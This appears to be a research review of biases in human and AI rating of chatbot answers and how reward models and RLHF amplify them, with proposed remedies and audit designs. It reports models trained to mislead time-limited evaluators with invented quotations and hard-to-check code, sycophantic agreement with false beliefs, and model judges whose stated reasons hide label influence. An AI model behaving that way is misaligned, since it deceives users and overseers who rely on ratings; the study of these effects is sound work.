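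New ratings may not correct a model's habit of using bold text. Raters' preference for bold text can be measured only when they compare an answer that has it with one that doesn't. If the model uses bold text in 20% of its answers, 32% of random pairs allow this comparison, but if it uses bold text in 93%, only 13% do.

Shapira and colleagues tested their analysis on sycophancy, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. Optimisation therefore amplifies whichever kind of answer the reward model scores higher, which was the correction on most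 of these questions.

They also conjecture that rewards favor sycophantic answers more when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person may share the mistaken belief. Public comparison sites collect ratings this way, but nobody seems to have tested the conjecture.

### Correctness, approval and reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three measures of an answer. The first is whether it is correct, which may take experts a long time to establish. The second is whether a person with limited time approves of it. The third is the score it gets during training, usually from a reward model that imitates such people, and this is the only measure that training directly raises.

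In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Raters approve 90% of its correct answers. They approve 40% of its wrong answers written in a plain tone and 70% of those written in a confident tone. The reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and 1 point for a confident tone. A quarter of both the right and the wrong answers sound confident before training, and all of them do afterwards.

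| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 60 |
| Average reward | 1.45 | 2.20 |
| Answers that raters approve | 73 | 82 |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 19 of 40 | 28 of 40 |

The model's answers are no more accurate than before, and its mistakes have become harder to catch. A developer who looked only at the reward and the approval rate would still think that the model had improved.

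### An early test with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues looked for this pattern in two tasks where they could check correctness. In the first, LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, a coding model of similar size wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed every test in a benchmark.

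For the reading task, the study used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so the study used a simple substitute for human judgement. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically judged a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

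People then evaluated answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 reading evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each question and could look at the passage. The ten programming evaluators, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

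| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward model, evaluators did worse than random guessing. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase.

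Reading evaluators used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540), so laziness does not explain the increase in errors. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

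However, the time limit mattered a great deal. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. At 250 words a minute, an evaluator could read about a fifth of a passage within the limit. People given an hour might have caught many of the errors.

### What made the wrong answers convincing

Some of the persuasion came from authority cues. In one example, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented quotations that named researchers and cited economic statistics. The evaluator agreed and gave the statistics as a reason. The untrained model also invented evidence, but it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant.

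The trained model also used techniques that would work on a reader who ignored authority. It sometimes quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. Its arguments were more consistent than those of the untrained model, which might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, and the flaws in its reasoning were subtler. An evaluator persuaded by a consistent argument with real quotations is judging the content, but with incomplete evidence.

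The programs misled people in a different way. Incorrect programs from the trained model often passed every test an evaluator wrote, while those from the untrained model typically failed the first one. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program. The trained model's incorrect programs were also more tangled, so evaluators found them harder to follow and had to rely on their tests. This is almost the opposite of processing fluency, because the code that was harder to read was more convincing.

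The analysis of the arguments is qualitative, so it can't show how much of the increase in false positives came from authority cues. Those cues probably contributed little to the increase for the programs.

### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the training caused much of the result. While trying to build on the experiment, they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

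The cause was in the training code, which cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage at all. The language model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it, so persuasive writing was the main way to earn a higher score.

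Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with Chatbot Arena votes, but gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but again shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage accounted for most of the gain.

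*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said that common training software cuts off long texts and that many companies cannot afford to avoid this. They had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article.

The second point has some merit, because raters often can't check an answer, and the experiment shows what may happen when the reward doesn't depend on checking. But Wen's evaluators could read at least part of the passage, and a developer would not normally hide the source material from a model that has to answer questions about it. The claim that ordinary training leaves correctness unchanged is therefore much weaker than it first appeared.

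The critique is weaker evidence on whether errors become more convincing, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations. A model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become harder to spot. Suppose evaluators accepted 70% of the repaired model's wrong answers, the rate Wen found after training. They would accept about 20 of its 28 wrong answers per 100. Before training, with a false positive rate of 47%, they would have accepted about 24 of 51. Users would be misled slightly less often overall, even though each error would be more likely to mislead them.

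The programming result is better supported. The training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. However, only ten people judged the programs, and the increase in their error rates was barely significant. Both of Wen's models were also small, and no one seems to have repeated the human study with a current model.

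### Warmth and familiar wording

Evidence from other kinds of training also suggests that training models to please readers can make them less accurate. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often on consequential tasks and affirmed more false beliefs, especially when the user expressed sadness. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the harm. The experiment shows what can happen when models are trained directly and strongly for warmth, but not how strongly training on ordinary ratings favours it.

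People do seem to give higher ratings to assistants that validate them. Wu and colleagues describe experiments with 2,405 people in which validating advice made users less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. The participants still preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more.

Preference training may also be one reason why chatbots overuse certain words and sound alike, though the mechanism is unsettled. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research that attributes the reduced variety in models' writing partly to raters' preference for familiar text. That would fit the processing fluency account, because familiar text is easier to read.

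### When the reward model exaggerates

The problems described so far came from the raters, and the reward model only reproduced them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately reward models reproduce raters' preferences about length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions so that the two versions of each answer differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, with the majority deciding, and four reward models judged the same pairs.

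In one example, a plain answer that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure became "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". The new version replaces short words with long ones and adds nothing, and Oppenheimer's readers disliked this kind of jargon.

The reward models chose vague answers and answers with jargon considerably more often than people did. For both features, they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Averaged across the five features, the presence of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

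By contrast, both the reward models and people strongly preferred lists, and they disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. This is some of the scarce experimental evidence that people like the formatting itself, although rewriting an answer as a list can also change its wording. The reward models also chose flattering answers about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time. Three commercial chatbots acting as judges chose them 75% to 85% of the time.

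The reward models' preference for jargon seems to come from their training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. This slight preference may have been reasonable if the people or models that used technical terms also tended to know more. But a reward model can learn the association and then apply it to an answer where the jargon adds nothing. In the terms of the lens model, it gives the cue too much weight for the new setting.

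The comparison is imperfect because the people who judged the rewritten pairs were not the ones who had labelled the training data, and a deliberate rewrite may make jargon more conspicuous than usual. With 100 pairs per feature, the human figures are also imprecise. But the gaps for jargon and vagueness are large, and recruiting more careful raters would not close them if the exaggeration arises in the reward model.

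*From Lists to Emojis* shows that a small amount of data can create this kind of bias. The researchers removed every example with bold text or lists from a dataset of about 71,600 comparisons. They then added pairs of answers that were identical except for the formatting, and always marked the formatted one as better. Adding just 0.7%, about 500 pairs, raised the reward model's preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. In a separate test, its preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. Real raters are less consistent, so 500 ordinary votes would have a much smaller effect. Further training with these reward models made a language model use more bold text and lists, even when the reward model had seen no biased pairs. Deleting formatted examples was therefore not enough to prevent the increase.

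Reward models also penalize expressions of uncertainty. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including some of the best available. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding that phrase to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Since people also marked fewer errors in assertive answers, this bias could have come from the human raters.

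### Correcting the reward model

One remedy is to add training examples in which the cue does not help. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs where neither answer had a given cue, such as jargon, added it to the answer that raters had rejected, and kept the original verdict. Training on many such pairs teaches a reward model not to prefer a poor answer because it contains the cue. The table shows how often the reward models disagreed with people before and after this training, or only the change where the paper does not give both figures.

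| Feature | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | down 22.8 points |
| Jargon | down 17.1 points |
| Length | down 3.4 points |
| Lists | 12.6% → 17.3% |
| Flattery | 40.6% → 44.4% |
| Average | 39.4% → 32.5% |

Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The method worked best where the reward model had exaggerated people's taste. It backfired for lists, because the reward models' preference for them already matched people's and the extra training weakened it. That is a problem for a developer who wants answers that people enjoy, but one who wants the reward to follow correctness has no reason to keep the preference.

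Fein and colleagues instead edit the reward model's internal calculations. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, h, before turning it into a score. The researchers average these lists for answers with a feature, such as hedging, and subtract the average for the same answers without it. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents the feature. They then remove that direction:

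$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

The term p · h measures how much of the feature the answer contains, and α sets how much of it to remove. With α = 1, the reward model can no longer use that direction.

The edit reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 in an older reward model that scored long answers higher. It also reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length edit and did not change after the hedging edit. The researchers consider a loss of less than five points acceptable, which is generous because about five points separate the top five models on that benchmark.

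The right strength for the edit varies by model. Fein and colleagues also measured whether reward models' preference for statements of high confidence correlated with the answers being correct. A full-strength edit raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where it apparently removed useful information about confidence along with the bias.

Flattery and agreement are harder to remove. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favored that answer in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they judged correctly without the suggestion. Edits that reduced this bias also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right, or had other drawbacks.

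Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common than in the original model. In the bold-text example, the same reasoning gives a penalty of 0.2, which cancels the bonus. The proposal is so far theoretical, and it requires a program that reliably detects agreement. A language model in training may learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

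### When one correction causes another problem

Attempts to correct a reward model's bias can go too far. Fein and colleagues tested several newer reward models that developers had trained on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers. Some of these models preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

Correcting for one cue can also shift the problem to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for every token it wrote. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. The penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in trivia accuracy, since neither measure changed when the model was trained without it.

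Confidence probably rose because hedges take up words, so a model trained to be brief can drop them, and the reward model scores confident answers higher anyway. This explains the drop in accuracy less well, which could partly reflect less room to work through a question. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, with four runs at each penalty level.

The usual checks would have missed this, because developers tend to test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, and training then produces different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer cannot tell from the fixed set alone whether a correction has removed the bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a model or select answers, then measuring the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy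 of the resulting answers. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough results to rule out such a shift. One of the 30 was the edit by Fein and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Lamparth paper. In a retest that involved selecting answers, the edit improved results with four of five reward models and worsened them with the fifth.

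## Whether raters can notice and correct the influence

A reward model would need less correction if raters noticed when a cue was influencing them and allowed for it. Most students in Nisbett and Wilson's study denied that liking or disliking a lecturer had affected their other ratings, though it had. People who rate chatbot answers judge many answers, so they have more chances than those students to learn what sways their ratings.

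### What people say they value and what they reward

Before rating any answers, participants in the PRISM dataset said how important various qualities were to them. For seven of these qualities, including factuality, fluency and safety, Chen and colleagues compared what participants had said with the scores they then gave to 29,347 answers. The researchers used features of the text to stand for each quality, such as counts of numbers and capitalised words for factuality. They also measured features that the survey had not mentioned, including length, formatting and refusal wording.

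The table shows how the score, on a scale from 1 to 100, changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in some of these features. It compares answers to the same prompt, holding the other features, the model and the answer's position on the screen constant.

| Feature | In the survey? | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.6 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Yes | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.9 |
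| Coherence | Yes | +1.6 |
| Phrases urging caution | Yes | +0.05 |
| Refusal wording | No | −2.1 |

Length had the strongest link with scores. The five features the survey left out together explained slightly more of the variation than the seven text measures.

Participants who called a quality important did not clearly give more weight to the text feature used to measure it. The choice of features may be at fault, rather than participants' self-knowledge. For example, numbers and capitalised words were used to measure factuality, but answers with more of them barely seemed more factual to participants, so someone who cared about facts had no reason to reward them.

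Chen and colleagues then tried scoring models on each quality by averaging other participants' impressions. People who gave a quality high priority did tend to favour models that scored well on it, and the link disappeared when the researchers matched each priority with the wrong quality. So people seem to know something about which qualities they reward. The evidence isn't decisive, because averaged impressions are also less noisy than word counts, and less noisy measures tend to show stronger links.

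People may not fully know where their impressions come from. Longer answers seemed more factual to participants, but nobody checked whether they were. The reasons participants gave for choosing an answer closely matched their impressions of it but had little to do with its measured features. Someone can honestly report choosing an answer because it seemed factual, without realising that its length made it seem so.

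People know more about the features they bring up themselves. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave less weight to length, even when the analysis used only requests from earlier conversations. A company that wants to know whether its raters like long answers should probably ask them about length, since their views on factuality or helpfulness are weak evidence of that preference. These results are all correlations, and the models date from 2023.

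### Explaining a choice they did not make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if someone changed their verdict. Fifty Prolific workers each chose the better answer in each of 20 pairs. After half of the choices, they had to explain their decision on a page that showed a single answer, presented as the one they had picked. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead. The workers pointed out the swap in 9% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never did.

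One worker had chosen an answer that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the worker praised its "specific and accurate information".

Some workers may have noticed a swap and said nothing. About 40% showed some sign of awareness, even if only in the final questionnaire, and some of the explanations fitted the original choice better than the answer shown. The workers also agreed with the dataset's original verdicts only 56% of the time, so many pairs may have been close calls, and close choices are easier to forget.

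Wu did not plant any authority or presentation cues, so the experiment can't show whether people notice their influence. But it suggests that written explanations are weak evidence of careful rating. Explanations of swapped choices were about as long as explanations of genuine choices and took about as long to write, so a supervisor could not have told them apart by length or writing time.

### Learning with and without the right answers

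A rater who can't detect a cue's influence could still learn that the cue is unreliable. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people learned to trust an accurate AI adviser more than an inaccurate one only when they saw the right answers. When they didn't see the answers, the difference in trust could have been due to chance.

Students discussed four questions with an adviser that was always right or always wrong. To test their trust, the adviser then argued against the correct answer that the student had been most confident about. An adviser with a perfect record talked 67% of students out of that answer when they had received feedback, compared with 38% when they had not. Students learned from the feedback which adviser to trust, but this also made them more likely to accept the good adviser's first mistake. Raters who learn that citations usually accompany correct answers may similarly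 be more likely to accept a wrong answer that has citations.

Feedback also helped less when people were unsure. In an earlier experiment, the final question was one the student had felt least confident about. The adviser still persuaded 61% of students, even though it had been wrong all four times before and they had been shown the right answer each time.

Some students saw only a one-line recommendation, with no conversation. With feedback, they followed it 25% of the time if earlier recommendations had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People can therefore learn from feedback how far to trust a cue on its own. Training similarly taught Unkelbach's participants to distrust legible statements. Feedback could probably also teach raters how far to trust citations or a confident tone, though neither experiment tested this.

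### How rating differs from taking advice

A person can give an adviser a low rating and still follow its advice. The students who met the always-wrong adviser in that earlier experiment rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, yet most accepted its last answer. In another experiment, without feedback, students thought the accurate adviser had made fewer errors than the inaccurate one, but the two persuaded them about equally often (90% and 89%). People may therefore notice faults when they rate an adviser without changing what they do. The evidence is mixed, because in the experiment where students began confident of the right answer, their estimates of the error rate matched the adviser's record only when they had feedback.

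In other ways, raters are worse placed than these students. The students judged one adviser after five conversations, whereas a rater often scores single answers from models whose names are hidden, and so has no track record to judge by. The students had also committed to an answer before the adviser spoke, while a rater usually reads the chatbot's answer first.

Having a firm view beforehand helped people resist false claims. Pooling their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that being right gave the AI adviser an advantage of about one percentage point when people were 50% confident in their own answer, and 17 points when they were 90% confident. Raters could try writing down their own answer before reading the model's, but this would protect only those who were right. On these deliberately difficult questions, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

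In these conversations, flattery was associated with more successful persuasion. Appeals to authority, which appeared in only 6% of conversations, were associated with less successful persuasion, but that link disappeared once the analysis included the other tactics. The advisers chose their own tactics and appealed to authority more when the student disagreed with them, so the weak results for authority may only mean that the advisers used it on students who were hard to persuade.

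### Hiding sources and splitting the score

Hiding the source of a text has the best experimental support of any remedy, and it requires no effort from the rater. When reviewers saw a Nobel laureate's name on a finance paper, 23% rejected it, compared with 65% when they saw a beginner's name. Hiding the name prevents this effect but leaves the tone, layout and citations in place, and a familiar style may still reveal which model wrote the text. Hiding the source also removes useful information if the model is truthfully labeled as trained for medicine.

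Asking raters to score accuracy, clarity and tone separately is a weaker remedy because of the halo effect. Separate scores can still help to show which ratings the influence affects, as they did when Marsh and Ware reanalysed the Dr. Fox experiments.

Asking raters to mark specific errors before they give a score works better, at least for translation, where it brought rankings closer to those of experts. It works only if raters find the errors, and Hosking's crowd workers missed most of the errors in assertive answers. A company could help by giving accuracy raters a plain list of the claims in an answer, without the bold text or confident tone, and asking other people to judge the full version. Whoever prepared the list would have to avoid dropping or altering claims. Nobody seems to have tested whether the method is worth the extra work.

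### More time, more knowledge and compulsory checks

More time should help raters who have something to check and know how to check it. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading task might have caught more errors if they had been given more than three minutes, but the researchers did not vary the time limit.

Spending more time with a persuasive text may do little by itself to help raters resist its influence. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who exchanged more messages with the adviser were persuaded about as often as others, or only slightly less often. This is weak evidence because people chose how long to talk, but an employer who wants better ratings should probably pay raters to check the text rather than to read it more slowly.

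Expertise helps when experts can check the content, as with Weisberg's irrelevant neuroscience, but a famous name still influenced widely cited finance researchers. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, students who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability gave more accurate initial answers, but the adviser persuaded them just as often. Self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of expertise, and only 3% of these ratings were "advanced". Still, the pattern suggests that companies should give experts questions whose answers they can check in the time allowed, and not rely on credentials to prevent influence.

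Raters rarely check citations when checking is optional. Kim's participants opened sources for only a minority of answers, though having sources still helped them reject wrong answers. Requiring raters to check sources might help more, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

Telling raters to check facts is not enough, since Hosking's workers had instructions to look facts up and still missed many errors. A company could instead accept a rating only if the rater copies out the sentence in the source that supports the claim. Checking every citation this way would be slow. Checking two at random from each answer would take less time and would still catch a model that invents most of its citations. Neither approach would catch a false claim that has no citation.

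### Answer keys and statistical adjustment

An answer key gives raters the feedback that Jones and colleagues found necessary. A company could mix questions with known answers into the ordinary work and show raters the right answer after they judge each one. Some of the wrong answers should be confident, well formatted and full of references, or raters will learn to trust those features.

The mixture also needs to be realistic. If half of the cited answers in the training questions are wrong, but only a tenth are in practice, raters will become too suspicious and reject good answers. The company would have to update the questions whenever a new model changed how well citations predicted correctness. Many requests also have no single right answer.

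Statistical adjustment corrects the totals after rating, without trying to change how raters judge. The evidence that it makes rankings more accurate is poor, because adjusted rankings on the French site agreed with benchmarks no better than raw ones did.

Adjusting for each rater's personal taste is even harder. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants differed considerably in how much they rewarded length, with an average weight of 0.23 on a standardised scale and a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. But participants had a median of six conversations each, which was too few to measure any one person's taste. Estimates from two random halves of each person's conversations had a correlation of only 0.02. Information about the individual improved predictions of which answer they would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, from a baseline of 65.8%.

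### Replacing people with model judges

Developers often use language models to judge answers because models are faster and cheaper than people. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, proposed a way to test such judges for twelve biases. In the test for authority bias, a model adds an invented citation to the worse of two answers. The judge shows the bias if it chose the better answer before the citation was added but chooses the worse one afterward.

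Source labels can also change a model's verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o judge 100 pairs of answers to factual questions. It chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer was labelled as coming from an expert and the other as coming from an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. At least 18 of the 100 verdicts therefore depended on the labels, but none of GPT-4o's written reasons mentioned them.

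People may be worse than GPT-4o at resisting the influence of source labels. In Zhu's experiment, swapping the "human" and "AI" labels on Wikipedia introductions changed the share of workers who chose the human-written text by 33 percentage points. A similar swap changed GPT-4o's choices by 4 points on factual questions and 16 points on short stories. The comparison is rough because the texts were different and Zhu's workers had reason to hurry.

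*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of six model judges, found that the effect varies widely between labels and models. Labels that described one author as educated and the other as uneducated changed Qwen3-235B's choices between stories by 74 points and GPT-4o's by 8. Gender labels had little consistent effect on any judge. Qwen mentioned the education labels in 76% of its explanations on factual questions but in only 13% on stories, where they strongly affected its choices, so a model's explanation of its verdict is no more dependable than a person's.

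Those judges are old models. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested seven language models, five of them from 2026. The new ones hardly ever changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, a common fault in earlier judges. The researchers also tested eight typed decision models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text and cost about a thirty-seventh as much. These did change their verdicts after a swap, and several favoured an answer attributed to a famous model. Emotional tone affected them most. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone reduced a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

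Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to both the better and the worse answer. A judge that penalizes such citations will underrate the better answer, and a test that changes only the worse answer would miss this mistake. Citations also make answers longer, so *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which tests judges for authority and formatting biases among others, controls for length when selecting answers. This keeps a preference for long answers from being mistaken for a preference for references.

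Using several judges may not cancel out their errors. Lukassen and colleagues found that the language models and the typed decision models tended to fail on the same prompts. Earlier research also found faults that many models share. For example, the commercial chatbots favored flattery more strongly than people did.

Model judges can also change their verdicts under pressure. Wu told thirteen of them that the answer they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider, and the median judge gave in 91% of the time. When Wu instead calmly told the judges that they had chosen the other answer, most corrected the mistake, which few human raters had done. But the judges, unlike the human raters, could reread their earlier reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1 had given only a verdict, it accepted this false claim 52% of the time, up from 1.5%.

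The best argument for model judges is that they are easy to test. A developer can show a model the same pair in both orders, with and without a label, without one showing affecting the next, and then discard the verdicts that change. Agreement with human raters is a less useful test, because a judge that has the same bias toward confident answers as people do will agree with them very well.

### Auditing a rating process

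A company that uses human raters can directly measure how presentation influences them. It could take a set of real answers and prepare two versions of each with the same wording, one with headings and bold text and the other plain. Raters would see the two versions side by side, in random order, and choose the better one. If presentation makes no difference, each format should win about half of the votes.

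Arena has found that its voters prefer one side of the screen, but the random order keeps this preference from biasing the result. Suppose being on the left adds ten percentage points to a version's chances and formatting adds five. The formatted version will win 65% of votes when it is on the left and 45% when it is on the right. The average is 55%, which shows the effect of formatting alone.

To detect a shift from 50% to 55%, the company needs about 784 independent votes:

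$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.5}{0.05}\right)^2 = 28^2 = 784$$

The 0.05 is the shift, and the 0.5 is the standard deviation of a single vote. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size. With 784 votes, the formatted version has to win more than about 53.5% to reach statistical significance.

Detecting a smaller shift, to 52.5%, would take about 3,100 votes, because halving the shift quadruples the number needed. Collecting them could still be worthwhile for a ranking, since a 52.5% win rate is equivalent to about 17 points on the chess-style scale, enough to reorder closely ranked models.

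Votes from the same person are not fully independent. If each rater casts 20 votes, and any two votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the company needs 2.9 times as many votes as it would if they were all independent, or about 2,270 votes from 114 people. It should also use many different answers, because formatting may suit a recipe better than a condolence letter.

Raters who see identical wording side by side may guess what the test is about. To avoid this, the company could show each rater only one of the two versions, next to an answer from another model, and compare how often each version wins. This is closer to ordinary rating but needs about 1,570 votes for each version, four times as many in total as the side-by-side test.

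### What an audit can attribute to bias

Suppose the formatted version wins 55% of the side-by-side votes. Unless this was chance, presentation must have caused the preference, because both versions made the same claims and their order was random. The preference is clearly a bias only if the company asked which answer was more likely to be accurate, since the two were equally accurate.

When raters see only one version, it is less clear whether the formatting misleads them. A rater might reasonably take tidy headings as a sign of a careful answer. To find out whether raters trust that sign too much, the company would have to check how often formatted and plain answers are correct in ordinary use.

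Suppose raters accept 78% of answers as accurate in the formatted version and 70% in the plain one. Experts then check 200 ordinary formatted answers and 200 plain ones, and find that 75% and 70% are correct. Formatting then justifies five points of extra trust, and raters give it eight. But the margin of error on the five points is about nine points either way, so raters could be giving formatting too little credit or far too much. Narrowing the margin to two points would take about 3,800 checked answers of each kind, which is much more work than collecting the raters' votes.

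Authority cues are harder to audit than layout because adding them can change what the text says. A citation adds the claim that a source exists and supports the text, and "definitely" makes the original claim stronger, so a rater who prefers one version may be responding to content. For citations, the company could keep the appearance constant and vary the link's destination, as Li and Aral did with valid and broken links. If supporting and irrelevant pages raise the score equally, raters are giving credit for support they have not checked. For source labels, the company can swap the labels without changing the text.

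An audit measures the average effect on a particular group of raters, but it cannot show which of their votes were mistaken. An overall result of 50% could also occur when one group likes headings and another dislikes them. Even so, a ranking site could use the measured effect in its style adjustment instead of a coefficient from ordinary votes. The adjustment would then no longer penalise a model for real quality that accompanies formatting. The site would still have to decide whether raters' liking for headings should count in a model's favour.
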